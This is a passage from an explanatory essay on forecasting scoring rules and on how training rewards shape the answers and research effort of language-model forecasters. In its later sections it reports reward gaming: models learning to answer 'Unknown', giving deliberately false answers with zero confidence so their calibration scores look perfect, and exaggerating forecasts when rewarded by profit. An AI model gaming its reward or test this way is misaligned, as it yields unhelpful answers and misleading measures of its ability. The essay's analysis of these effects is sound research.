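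On the ten questions at the start of this section, subtracting the market's score would remove the forecaster's advantage from answering only the questions she was surer of. If the market's probabilities matched hers, her adjusted score would be zero whichever questions she answered. But the adjustment can create a new advantage for a forecaster who knows less than the market. Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on every question, so his plain average doesn't depend on which ones he answers. If the market is well calibrated, his expected score is about 0.20 worse than the market's where its probability is 95%, but only 0.01 worse where it is 60%. He could look almost as accurate as the market by answering only questions where its probability is near 50%.

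Dominus found this pattern in more than 400,000 ForecastBench forecasts. When the market's Brier score rose by 0.10 from one question to another, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. The effect was much smaller among the 90 strongest entries. It also made little difference to the human superforecasters, who beat the market by 0.0173. Correcting for their mix of questions would have widened that margin by only 0.0006.

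The lack of shared questions is a more serious limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. It acknowledges that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and says the institute will collect new human forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had objected in April that the comparison wasn't head-to-head. The adjustment is still much better than none. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus reports, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.81 for Peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

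### Good forecasters answer more questions

A person's choice of questions can be evidence of skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, extended a psychometric model of forecasts to include which questions each person chose to answer. They found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and that adding data on these choices to the forecasts improved the estimates of ability.

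This finding should partly reassure anyone who fears that people reach the top mainly by answering very few questions. It doesn't show whether good forecasters also pick easier questions, or why they answer more. A median fill-in would produce this pattern if people followed its incentives, since forecasters who can beat the group gain from every extra question they answer, and the rest gain from skipping. Enthusiasm would produce it too, because keen people probably answer more questions and research them better.

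Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could give forecasters an incentive to participate. If a platform paid people according to estimated ability, and the estimate rose with the number of questions answered, people would answer more questions. But weak forecasters could answer more as easily as strong ones, so the number of answers would become worse evidence of skill.

### Blank answers from language models

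A language model in training can't look for easy questions, but the penalty for an unreadable answer matters in the same way as the penalty for a human forecaster who leaves a question blank. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues penalized unreadable answers by 1.0 during training and 0.25 at test time.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question about an event with a 70% chance. Three attempts report 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the fourth contains no readable number. If the penalty for an unreadable answer is 0.25 and the event doesn't happen, the unreadable attempt scores best, and training makes such answers more likely. If the event happens, it scores worst. On average, it scores only 0.0175 below the group's mean, so training discourages it very weakly. With a penalty of 1.0, the unreadable attempt scores worst in both cases, and on average it scores 0.58 below the mean, 33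 times as far. The differences among the three readable forecasts are the same under both penalties, so the larger penalty trains the model to give readable forecasts without changing which forecast is best.

The milder penalty, which gives a blank answer a Brier score of 0.25, is riskier when a model is overconfident. If the model reports 0.9 on events that have a 50% chance, its expected Brier score is 0.41, so it does better on average by leaving the answer blank. Training could then teach it to stop answering before it learned to give better probabilities. A developer can also get the sign wrong. When the reward is the negative Brier score, giving an unreadable answer a reward of zero scores that answer as a perfect forecast.

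At test time, scoring a missing answer as 0.25 makes sense for an occasional formatting error, since a user who gets no answer can assume 50%. But it can make a model look better than it is if the model tends to fail on the questions it finds hardest. If a model would have averaged 0.35 on a tenth of the questions and leaves them blank, its overall score improves by 0.01. The best model in the 2025 experiment beat OpenAI's o1 by about that much, 0.190 to 0.202. Comparisons this close are easier to trust if they include the number of blanks.

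If the instructions let a model decline to answer, the penalty for declining determines the range of beliefs for which declining gives a better expected score than answering, just as it does for a person. (Some trained models do answer "Unknown"; see *What trained models do with hard questions*.) A developer who wants a probability for every question can set the penalty at 0.25 or higher, and one who wants the model to pass uncertain cases to a human can set it lower.

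### Choosing bets

Question selection also comes back when someone uses a model's forecasts to decide which bets to place. Turtel and colleagues simulated this with 1,265 test questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market. They compared each forecast with the market price at the same moment. If the model's probability was higher, they bought one share that would pay a dollar if the event happened. If it was lower, they bet a share against the event. They added one cent to the cost of each share for fees and price movements. Then they ranked the bets by expected profit, according to the model's own probability, and compared three rules for when to stop:

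1. Take only bets with an expected profit per share, in dollars, above the model's ECE.
2. Take every bet with a positive expected profit after fees.
3. Bet on every question, even when the model expects a loss.

Under the third rule, their best forecaster, which combined seven runs of a trained model, made $52 on bets costing $433. A second trained model made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39. Stopping at the ECE threshold kept almost all the profit and avoided a run of losing bets at the end. But a real trader couldn't have used exactly that threshold, because it depends on how the test questions turned out.

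Nearly all of the best forecaster's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Its bets on those questions won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied and returned about 20%. When market prices were near 0% or 100%, its bets did no better than chance. Similarly, in Dominus's data, forecasters came closest to the market on the questions with the most uncertain market prices.

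The total profit of $52 is probably not luck, because chance would typically move it by about $14 in either direction if the questions were independent. But the $13 lead over o1 could easily be luck, and an extra four cents a share in trading costs would have wiped out nearly all of the profit.

The same forecaster was less accurate than the market overall, with a Brier score of 0.190 compared with 0.151. It could still make money because each bet was for one share, so its forecast affected the profit only by being above or below the price. Suppose the market's probability is 50% and the true chance is 60%. A model that forecasts 60% buys a share for 51 cents and makes an average profit of 9 cents. A model that forecasts 95% makes the same bet and the same average profit, although its expected Brier score is 0.36, worse than the market's 0.25.

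Turtel and colleagues used profit only as a test. As a training reward, it would give a model much less reason to be honest than the Brier score does. Under the second rule, an honest report would earn the same as any other report on the same side of the price. The first rule would favour exaggeration. Suppose a model believes 54% and the market says 50%, so that a share offers an expected profit of 3 cents. If the threshold is 6.2 cents, matching the best forecaster's ECE of 0.062, an honest report leads to no bet. Reporting 58% raises the apparent profit to 7 cents, so the bet goes ahead and the model earns 3 cents on average.

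## How much effort a question earns under a summed score

A forecaster who answers every question and always reports her belief still has to decide how much work to do first. Strict properness doesn't determine how much, because someone who has read nothing, believes 50% and says 50% is reporting honestly. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the problem with an expert who can pay to flip a coin of unknown bias before forecasting how it will land. Under every proper scoring rule, she does best to report what she believes after the flips, but the number of flips worth paying for depends on the rule.

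### What research is worth

Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with belief $b$ expects a loss of $b(1-b)$. Research will change her belief to some new value $B$. She can't predict $B$, but its average must be $b$, because if she expected the research to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Her expected loss after the research is the average of $B(1-B)$, so the research improves her expected score by

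$$b(1-b) - E[B(1-B)] = E[B^2] - b^2 = E[(B-b)^2].$$

The value of research is therefore the expected squared change in her belief. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves the same equality for any series of belief changes by someone who updates correctly.

Suppose a forecaster believes 50%, and an afternoon of reading will move her to either 20% or 80%. Her belief moves by 0.3 either way, so the reading is worth $0.3^2 = 0.09$. On another question she believes 2%, and an afternoon of reading has a one-in-five chance of raising her belief to 10% and otherwise lowers it to zero. That reading is worth $0.2\times0.08^2 + 0.8\times0.02^2 = 0.0016$, about 1/56 as much.

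Research on the second question can reduce her expected loss by at most 0.0196, because even learning the answer for certain only removes the loss she already expects at a belief of 2%. At a belief of 50%, the most she could gain is 0.25.

The difference is smaller under the log score, where the value of research is the expected fall in *entropy*. For a belief $b$, entropy is $-b\ln b-(1-b)\ln(1-b)$. The first afternoon raises the expected score by 0.193 and the second by 0.033, a ratio of about 6, compared with 56 under the Brier score. Only the ratios are comparable, because log and Brier points are different units.

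All of this assumes she draws the right conclusions from what she reads. Suppose the reading supports 40% or 60%, but she overreacts and moves to 20% or 80%. The squared movement is still 0.09, but her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.25 to 0.28. Augenblick and Rabin examined the beliefs of more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who judge their research by how much it changed their minds will probably overrate it.

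A forecaster also has to guess how useful research will be before doing it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) tested a related skill in language models. It asked eight models to propose smaller questions whose answers would shed light on 293 larger ones, then measured how far prediction-market prices moved when each smaller question was resolved. More capable models chose better questions, but even the strongest three, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random dates. A forecaster who can't tell which research will be informative may misdirect her effort even if the scoring rule gives her the right incentives.

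### The scoring rule sets the stakes

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a benchmark of 100 questions. Half are as uncertain as a coin toss, and the other half are about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and says 50% on the rest, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events, but gets her score on the even-odds questions down from 0.25 to 0.15. Her average is about 0.10, so she ranks well ahead of the first forecaster.

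The two forecasters would almost tie under the log score. If the second uses her skill to move each 50% belief to about 18% or 82%, she averages −0.338 and the first averages −0.347.

Neither result shows which forecaster is more useful, since that depends on what people do with the forecasts. Suppose a city can take a precaution against a flood for $5 million, and an unprepared city would suffer $100 million in damage. It should act whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. If the current forecast is 2%, research with a one-in-five chance of raising it to 10% is worth $1 million, because in that case the city spends $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. If the current forecast is 50%, research that moves it to 20% or 80% is worth nothing to the city, because it would take the precaution either way. Yet the research on the 50% forecast improves the expected Brier score 56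 times as much as the research on the 2% forecast.

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. For the Brier score, one such problem has many readers who can each buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, at prices spread evenly between zero and a dollar. The average reader's profit from the research is half the squared change in belief. The log score corresponds to a crowd with many more readers whose prices are near zero or a dollar. A developer who picks a scoring rule therefore also picks a set of imaginary readers, who may be nothing like the city with its 5% threshold.

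### Dividing effort among questions

Research usually has diminishing returns. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula that also fits the coin of unknown bias. If every bias was equally likely at first, the expert has seen $n$ flips, and she now puts the chance of heads at $\mu$, one more flip improves her expected Brier score by

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{(n+3)^2}.$$

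The first flip improves her expected score by 0.028 and the ninth by about 0.002. Suppose she counts the effort of each flip as 0.002 points and stops when the next flip would improve her expected score by less than that. If heads and tails come up about equally often, she flips nine times. If the first five flips are all tails, she stops there, because heads already looks unlikely and another flip would improve her expected score too little to justify the effort.

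A forecaster with many questions and limited time does best to spend each hour on the question where it will improve her total score most. She ends up with the same marginal return on every question she works on, and spends no time on questions where the first hour would improve her score by less than that.

Suppose she has one question of each kind from the example above, and that $h$ hours of work capture a fraction $h/(h+1)$ of the potential value of research on a question. One hour captures half of the value and three hours capture three quarters. If she has ten hours and the organiser uses the Brier score, she should spend 9 hours and 35 minutes on the even-odds question and 25 minutes on the rare event. If she has less than six and a half hours, she should ignore the rare event. Under the log score, she should spend about two and a half of the ten hours on the rare event, or one hour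 if she has only five.

The forecaster answers both questions honestly under either rule. But her 2% on the rare event may be a base rate she looked up in a minute, and someone reading her forecast couldn't tell whether she had spent a minute or a week on it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom study this problem for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If how burdensome an employee finds her work depends on her total effort, paying her more for one task draws her attention away from the others. Their example is paying teachers according to students' test scores, which critics said would make them teach the tested skills instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. They show that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay when an important part of the job is hard to measure. A forecasting organiser has reason to hesitate before paying a flat fee, since the students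 in Burkina Faso who got one gave noisier forecasts than those who were paid for accuracy.

The reward for effort also depends on the size of the prize fund. An organiser with a budget of $1,000 and 100 questions can pay at most $10 on each. The afternoon of reading then earns an average of 90 cents on an even-odds question and 1.6 cents on the rare-event question, and few people would do either for the money.

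### Scoring rules designed to reward effort

An organiser could always strengthen the incentive by scaling up every payment, so the useful comparison is between rules with the same maximum payment. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) look for the proper rule that gives the largest reward for doing the research when payments must stay between 0 and 1. They took up the problem because the ordinary quadratic rule had failed to motivate students who graded one another's work.

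For a single question, the best scoring rule for encouraging research offers the forecaster a choice between two bets that have the same expected score before any research. If her starting belief is 50%, one bet scores 1 if the event happens and the other scores 1 if it doesn't. She expects 0.5 without research and 0.8 if research moves her belief to 20% or 80%. Research therefore raises her expected score by 0.3, compared with 0.09 under the Brier score.

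For the event with a 2% chance, one bet pays 1 if the event happens, and the other pays about 0.02 if it doesn't. Research is worth 0.0163, ten times as much as under the Brier score. Li and colleagues call such rules *V-shaped* because the forecaster's expected payment, plotted against her belief, forms a V with its lowest point at her starting belief.

These rules have two weaknesses. The first is that the organiser has to know the starting belief. If he doesn't, the Brier score is a reasonable choice, and Li and colleagues prove that its worst-case reward for effort is within a constant factor of the best any rule could guarantee. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the Brier and log scores are each optimal under different assumptions about what the organiser knows. The second weakness is that the bets only reveal which side of the starting belief the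 forecaster is on. If she believes 60%, she earns the same by reporting 60% or 99%. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this with almost no loss of effort, though only that small amount then discourages her from exaggerating.

Risk aversion widens the gap between the Brier score and the two bets. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) studies a forecaster who dislikes a given gamble equally at every level of wealth, like the one in the last column of the hedging table. If she is as risk-averse as the forecaster in that column, the reading on the even-odds question is worth only 0.071 to her under the Brier score, instead of 0.09, because acting on it means giving up the certain 0.75 she can earn by saying 50%. With the two bets she has no safe option, so the reading is worth 0.32 to her, slightly more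 than to someone who doesn't mind risk.

Liu and Saona also characterise the rules under which such forecasters report honestly, however risk-averse they are. Apart from some special treatment of reports of 0% and 100%, these rules either ignore the report or pay a fixed higher amount when the outcome reported as more likely happens. The two bets at 50% are one such rule. An organiser who wants an exact probability therefore has to know how risk-averse the forecaster is, or pay in lottery tickets.

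### Linking questions

Li and colleagues' most surprising result is about several questions at once. Suppose a forecaster faces ten even-odds questions, and reading one long document has an independent 10% chance of settling each. The organiser can pay at most $100. If he pays $10 for each correct answer, the forecaster expects $50 without reading the document and $55 if she reads it, so reading it is worth $5 to her.

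Now suppose she chooses one question after reading, and earns $100 if she gets it right. The document has a 65% chance of settling at least one question, so she expects about $83 if she reads it and $50 if she doesn't. Reading is now worth about $33, with the same maximum payment. With more questions, the gap grows roughly in proportion to their number, because any one of them is less likely to be settled.

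Li and colleagues call this a *max-over-separate* rule. It scores the forecaster only on the question where their own report implies the highest expected score. They prove that the best such rule provides at least an eighth of the strongest possible incentive, while adding up or averaging separate scores can do worse by a factor proportional to the number of questions. For a risk-neutral forecaster, paying for one question drawn at random is equivalent to averaging, so this method, which Blanco and colleagues recommended to prevent hedging between tasks, can provide a very weak incentive for effort.

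The max rule has a drawback if the organiser wants all ten forecasts, because nine of the answers don't affect the payment. The forecaster has no reason to lie about those nine or to think about them. If each question needed its own research, she would stop once she had settled one.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting where each question has its own research cost, and research either reveals the answer or reveals nothing. Suppose there are ten even-odds questions, and $1 of effort on any one always reveals its answer. If the organiser pays for each question separately, he must offer just over $2 per right answer, or just over $20 in all, because the forecaster would get half of them right by guessing. If he pays only when all ten are right, a prize of just over $10 is enough, because a forecaster who guesses on every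 question has less than one chance in a thousand of winning it.

MacDonald and Marx (2001) reach a similar conclusion in *Adverse specialization* about employees who would rather concentrate on one of several activities. An employee who can earn large rewards only by succeeding at several of these activities will treat them as complements.

Linking questions can encourage dishonesty when research can fail. If the forecaster has settled nine questions but found nothing on the tenth, an all-or-nothing prize gives her a reason to guess, and her guess looks just like the nine answers she knows. Hartline and colleagues' *threshold rule* removes that reason by giving "don't know" the same expected reward as a guess. She gets half the prize for nine right answers and one "don't know", a quarter for eight and two, and nothing if any answer is wrong.

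Their other design, the *truncated rule*, adds up the scores on individual questions, subtracts a constant, and limits the result to between zero and the budget. It saves money because totals over many questions rarely get near their extremes. Suppose there are 100 even-odds questions, and $1 of effort on a question has a 50% chance of revealing its answer. A right answer earns $5, a "don't know" earns $2.50 and a wrong answer earns nothing. The total could reach $500, but for someone who researches every question it will nearly always be between $335 and $415. If the organiser subtracts $85 and caps the payment at $330, the incentive to work hardly changes.

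If he subtracts more, guessing can pay better than honesty. With $235 subtracted and a cap of $180, an honest forecaster who has done no research earns $15. If she guesses every answer instead, she expects about $19, because her payment can't fall below zero. Hartline and colleagues warn that truncating payments in this way can make a rule that rewarded honesty reward dishonesty instead. They prevent this by choosing the constant so that a forecaster who does no work gets half the budget, far from both limits.

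The better of the two designs is guaranteed to achieve only 1/1,091 of the best possible value, although it may do far better in practice. A bigger limitation for forecasting is the assumption that research reveals either the answer or nothing. Reading about an election is more likely to move a belief from 50% to 80%, and a forecaster who needs a string of right answers will then say "Yes" instead of reporting 80%. Summed scores may motivate less work, but they do get the forecaster to report the 80%.

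### Whether a model has a cost of effort

A language model doesn't get tired, so the economics of effort applies to it only if its training or use penalizes or limits work. Developers can penalize long answers and the use of search or other tools, or they can limit the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) shows how a penalty on resource use changes which tool an AI agent should choose. One tool has a value of 0.8 and uses 4 units of the resource, and another has a value of 0.5 and uses 1. If each unit reduces the reward by 0.3, the first tool lowers the reward by 0.4 overall and the second raises it by 0.2. An agent that ranked the tools by value alone would wrongly choose the first.

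Even a tiny penalty on tokens can eliminate a forecasting model's research on rare events. Suppose training subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every thousand tokens, and researching a question takes 5,000. The penalty of 0.005 is small compared with the 0.09 that research gains on the even-odds question, but about three times the 0.0016 it gains on the rare one. A model trained on the Brier score would then do better to skip research on rare events, as a person would.

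A limit on tokens or searches works differently. If it applies to each question separately, using the full allowance on a rare event takes nothing away from other questions, so the model has no reason to economise. If a batch of questions shares one allowance, using more on one question leaves less for the others, as with the two questions that share ten hours.

If effort isn't penalised, the reward favours any research that improves the forecast, even slightly. But the training signal may be too small and noisy for the model to learn from. Suppose a model researches a question in half of its attempts, and training compares those attempts with the rest. On an even-odds question, the researched attempts score 0.21 better in four cases out of five and 0.39 worse in the fifth. It takes about 28 such questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

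Rare events are much harder to learn from:

| What happens on the rare-event question | How often | Effect of research on the Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Research lowers the forecast to 0%, and the event doesn't happen | 80% | +0.0004 |
| Research raises the forecast to 10%, and the event doesn't happen | 18% | −0.0096 |
| Research raises the forecast to 10%, and the event happens | 2% | +0.1504 |

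The research pays off only because of the last row. Reaching the same two standard errors takes about 730 questions, or about 190 under the log score. If training includes only 50 questions of this kind, there is a 36% chance that the last row never occurs, and then the research looks harmful on average. (Reward standardisation would change these stakes as well as the reports; see *Overconfidence produced by the training algorithm*.)

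A model may keep researching rare events even when the signal from them is weak. A person who knows the scoring rule can decide that a question isn't worth her time, but a model mostly carries over habits from other questions. If it has learned on even-odds questions that searching first improves its score, it may search on rare ones too. It may also learn to tell the two kinds apart and put less effort into the rare ones, or never develop the special skills they need. Knowing the scoring rule isn't enough to predict which will happen, so the evidence has to come from how models search (see *What trained models do with hard questions*).

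### Weighting questions by importance

The simplest remedy is to multiply each question's score by a weight that reflects its importance. A strictly proper score multiplied by a positive constant is still strictly proper, so the honest report remains best on every question. The value of research grows in proportion to the weight. With a weight of 56, research on the rare event is worth as much as research on the even-odds question.

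The organiser must fix the weight before the outcome is known. Suppose he decides afterwards that the floods that happened were the important questions and counts them ten times as much as the floods that didn't. If $w_1$ is the weight when the event happens and $w_0$ the weight when it doesn't, the best report under the Brier score is

$$r = \frac{w_1 b}{w_1 b + w_0(1-b)}.$$

For a belief of 2%, that is 17%. Training a model on extra copies of the disasters that happened gives it the same incentive.

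Large weights also make totals depend on a few outcomes. If a forecaster says 2% on a question with weight 56 and the event happens, she loses 54 points. She would lose only 25 in total by saying 50% on a hundred even-odds questions. A forecaster who dislikes risk therefore has more reason to hedge on the heavily weighted question. In training, the weight multiplies the noise as much as the signal, so the model still needs about 730 rare-event questions to learn that the research helps, however large the weight is.

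Weighting the questions helps even less when the organiser has a fixed prize fund. Suppose the two questions start with equal shares of the money. To make research equally rewarding on both, the organiser has to put 98% of the fund on the rare event. Research on either question is then worth about 0.003 in the original units. This doubles the incentive on the rare event, which was 0.0016, but cuts the incentive on the other question to about a thirtieth of what it was.

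Changing the scoring rule for the rare question would be more effective, since the two bets made research there worth ten times as much without taking any money from the other question. The organiser could also choose the bets to suit the user. For the city, one bet would pay $1 if the flood happens and the other about 5 cents if it doesn't, so a forecaster who puts the chance of a flood at exactly 5% would expect to earn the same from either. Research would then raise the earnings of a forecaster who starts at 2% in proportion to what it saves the city. She would also need a small Brier payment to have any reason to state her exact probability.

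Hartline and colleagues also give each question its own value. When research usually succeeds, their method picks questions by the ratio of value to effort required, so several questions that take little effort can displace an important one. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest avoiding this competition by putting tasks that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure into separate jobs. A tournament could likewise give rare events their own forecasters and prize fund, so that time spent on floods no longer takes time away from elections.

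## What trained models do with hard questions

A model can neglect a hard question by doing little work on it or by giving no real answer. Missing answers are easier to detect than low effort, and the reward clearly affects how often they occur.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate about 52,000 questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on these questions and called the resulting model OpenForecaster. It names one answer to each question, without a list of options to choose from, and states the probability that this answer is right.

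### Why a model might answer "Unknown"

One of the rewards they tried is a version of the Brier score. If the model states a probability of $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong answer loses $q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model gets the highest average score by honestly reporting its chance of being right, so its reported probability $q$ equals its true chance $p$. An honest answer then scores $p^2$ on average, which is 0.25 when the chance is 50% but only 0.0025 when it is 5%. Writing "Unknown" with a probability of zero always scores zero, so an honest guess is never worse on average, but on a hard question it is barely better.

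Chandak and colleagues compared this with a reward that adds one point for a right answer. An honest answer then earns $p+p^2$ on average, which is 0.0525 when $p$ is 5%, or 21 times as much as before. The extra point is worth $p$ on average whatever probability $q$ the model states, so the model still does best by reporting $q=p$.

The model trained on the Brier-type reward alone answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples, while the model trained with the extra point did so in about 4%. The extra point also made the model's answers more accurate, but its average Brier-type score on the validation questions was about the same. We would expect this from the formula. If a model replaces "Unknown" on 36% of questions with guesses that are right 5% of the time, and reports 5% confidence in them, its accuracy rises by 1.8 percentage points but its average score rises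 by only 0.0009.

Chandak and colleagues think the model stopped guessing because low-confidence guesses earned so little even when they were right. They didn't test this explanation separately. A right answer with a stated probability of 5% earns 0.0975 under the first reward and 1.0975 under the second. If guesses have a 5% chance of being right and the model states that probability, their average advantage over "Unknown" takes about 300 questions to reach twice its standard error under the first reward, and about 80 under the second.

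Overconfidence could also be responsible. Under the first reward, a model whose guess has a 5% chance of being right loses points on average if it states more than 10%, so it would do better to answer "Unknown". With the extra point, it can state up to 28% before "Unknown" becomes the better choice. Qwen3-8B was overconfident enough for this to matter. In one of the comparisons, its average score before training was −0.009, slightly worse than always answering "Unknown". Training may have taught it to stop guessing before it learned to state lower probabilities. Mild penalties for unreadable answers carry the same risk.

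Answering "Unknown" with a probability near zero when asked to name the new prime minister isn't dishonest, since the model has no reason to believe that answer is correct. But it leaves the reader without a best guess, although some best guesses are of little use. Asked what the actress Donna D'Errico would call her AI voice service, OpenForecaster answered "Donna Voice" with a probability of 10%. The articles in the prompt didn't mention the real name, which was "Call Donna D."

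### How many points a right answer needs

The Brier-type reward that Chandak and colleagues started with is identical to the full reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. Their extra point is therefore a second point for being right. If a right answer earns $\lambda$ points, an honest answer has an expected reward of

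$$\lambda p - p(1-p) = p^2 + (\lambda-1)p.$$

| Points for a right answer | Honest answer with a 5% chance | Honest answer with a 50% chance | What trained models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0475 | −0.25 | Gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | Answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples |
| 2 | 0.0525 | 0.75 | Answered "Unknown" in about 4% of samples |

The first row comes from an experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and the other two from OpenForecaster, so the models and questions differ. When the reward gives no points for a right answer, a model scores best by giving an answer that is certainly false and assigning it a probability of zero. In the *Beyond Binary Rewards* experiment, accuracy fell to about zero, while the Brier score and ECE were both perfect.

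On an open-ended question, the model chooses which statement to assess, and false statements are the easiest to assess perfectly. Choosing one is a form of question selection. On a yes-or-no question, the organiser chooses the statement, so the model can't avoid the question even when it is scored only by the Brier score. Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score alone, with no points for correctness, on the 2,000 yes-or-no questions they added to the training set.

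With one point for a right answer, a likelier answer always earns more than a less likely one, because $p^2$ rises with $p$. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves a more general version. At a stated confidence of $q$, the Brier penalty is $(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $q^2$ for a wrong one. The first minus the second is $1-2q$, which is never more than 1, so the point always makes up for the extra penalty on a right answer given with low confidence.

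The argument works for any proper scoring rule that limits this difference, provided the bonus is large enough. The log score doesn't limit it. At a confidence of 5%, the penalty is 2.9 points larger for a right answer than for a wrong one, and at 0.1% it is 6.9 points larger. With the log score and a one-point bonus, an honest answer scores higher on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence only if the honest answer has more than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the bonus to five points lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite bonus eliminates it.

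The researchers tested this with a guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence if it was unsure. The model trained with the Brier penalty predicted 34% of the draws correctly and was well calibrated, while the model trained with the log penalty answered −1 almost every time.

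The log penalty did much less harm on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier penalty, and the model didn't collapse into useless answers. One reason may be that the HotpotQA prompt never suggested giving up, since training can reinforce only what a model tries. *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests that the outcome depends on the data and model size.

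One point for a correct answer seems to have been enough to maintain accuracy on HotpotQA. A model trained only to give right answers reached 63.0% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for a model trained with the Brier penalty as well. The penalty cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03. But the test questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Forecasting questions are often much harder, and OpenForecaster answered only 33% of its test questions correctly after training.

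Developers can also protect accuracy by restricting what the calibration reward can change. In another experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the researchers took a model they had already trained for accuracy and applied the Brier reward only to the part of its output that discussed and stated its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, though ECE was 0.08 instead of 0.03.

Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance requires more care. The researchers also tried giving one point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. This makes "I don't know" the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. They warn that a model trained this way may stop attempting difficult questions, and then it can't learn to answer them.

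The number of points also affects how much effort is worthwhile. With one point, research that raises the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while research that raises it from 50% to 55% adds 0.0525, seven times as much. With two points, the gains are 0.0575 and 0.1025, so the gain on the easier question is less than twice as large. Chandak and colleagues measured how often models attempted an answer, not how much effort they put into it, so their comparison doesn't show whether models respond to this difference.

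### Better evidence and better forecasts

OpenForecaster received a few passages from news articles during training, so it didn't need to search. Ye and colleagues trained their model, AlphaBet, to do its own research. It can search a dated news archive, read full articles and run short programs before it forecasts. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open-weight model, and trained it to forecast 1,028 events from Polymarket, each at three or more dates before the outcome was known. They left out reward standardisation, which did worse in their tests (see *Overconfidence produced by the training algorithm*).

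On 230 later events, training raised the share of forecasts whose top choice was correct from 41.6% to 50.5% and cut the average Brier score (on the 0-to-2 scale) from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome equal probability would have scored 0.771.

An improvement like this can come from a smaller information gap, a smaller reporting gap or both. For a yes-or-no question, call $a$ the probability that everything in the archive supports, $h$ the probability that the evidence the model found supports, and $r$ its report. Under the Brier score, the average loss relative to an ideal forecaster who has read the whole archive is

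$$E[(a-r)^2] = E[(a-h)^2] + E[(h-r)^2].$$

The first term on the right is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap. There is no cross term because $h$ is the average of $a$ over everything the model's evidence leaves open. Some further articles would push the probability up and others down, and on average these changes cancel. The split holds only if the model's evidence contains nothing from outside the archive, such as a leaked outcome.

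Nobody can observe $a$ or $h$ for a real event, so Ye and colleagues couldn't measure the two gaps directly. They estimated how much training had improved each skill by swapping evidence between models:

1. They saved the articles and search results that the untrained and trained models had found for each forecast, and removed the models' reasoning, notes and predictions.
2. They gave each set of articles to four models, which had to forecast from it without doing any research of their own.
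3. They also asked the same four models to forecast from the question alone.

The table shows the average Brier scores.

| Model making the forecast | With articles the untrained model found | With articles the trained model found | With no articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
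| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four models did better with the articles found by AlphaBet, the trained model, by between 0.011 and 0.016. Two of the four were from other companies, so AlphaBet hadn't just learned to find articles that suited its own way of forecasting. Better reporting made a bigger difference, since AlphaBet beat the untrained model by 0.058 to 0.060 when both had the same articles.

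AlphaBet also beat the untrained model by 0.035 when neither model had articles, so more than half of that reporting gain doesn't depend on them. The rest of the gain suggests that AlphaBet learned to draw better conclusions from what it read.

The gain from better searching may look small partly because the untrained model already searched fairly well. The articles it found improved GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 0.102 over having no articles, and the trained model's articles produced an improvement about 11% larger. Both models also searched the same archive, which limits how much better any search could be.

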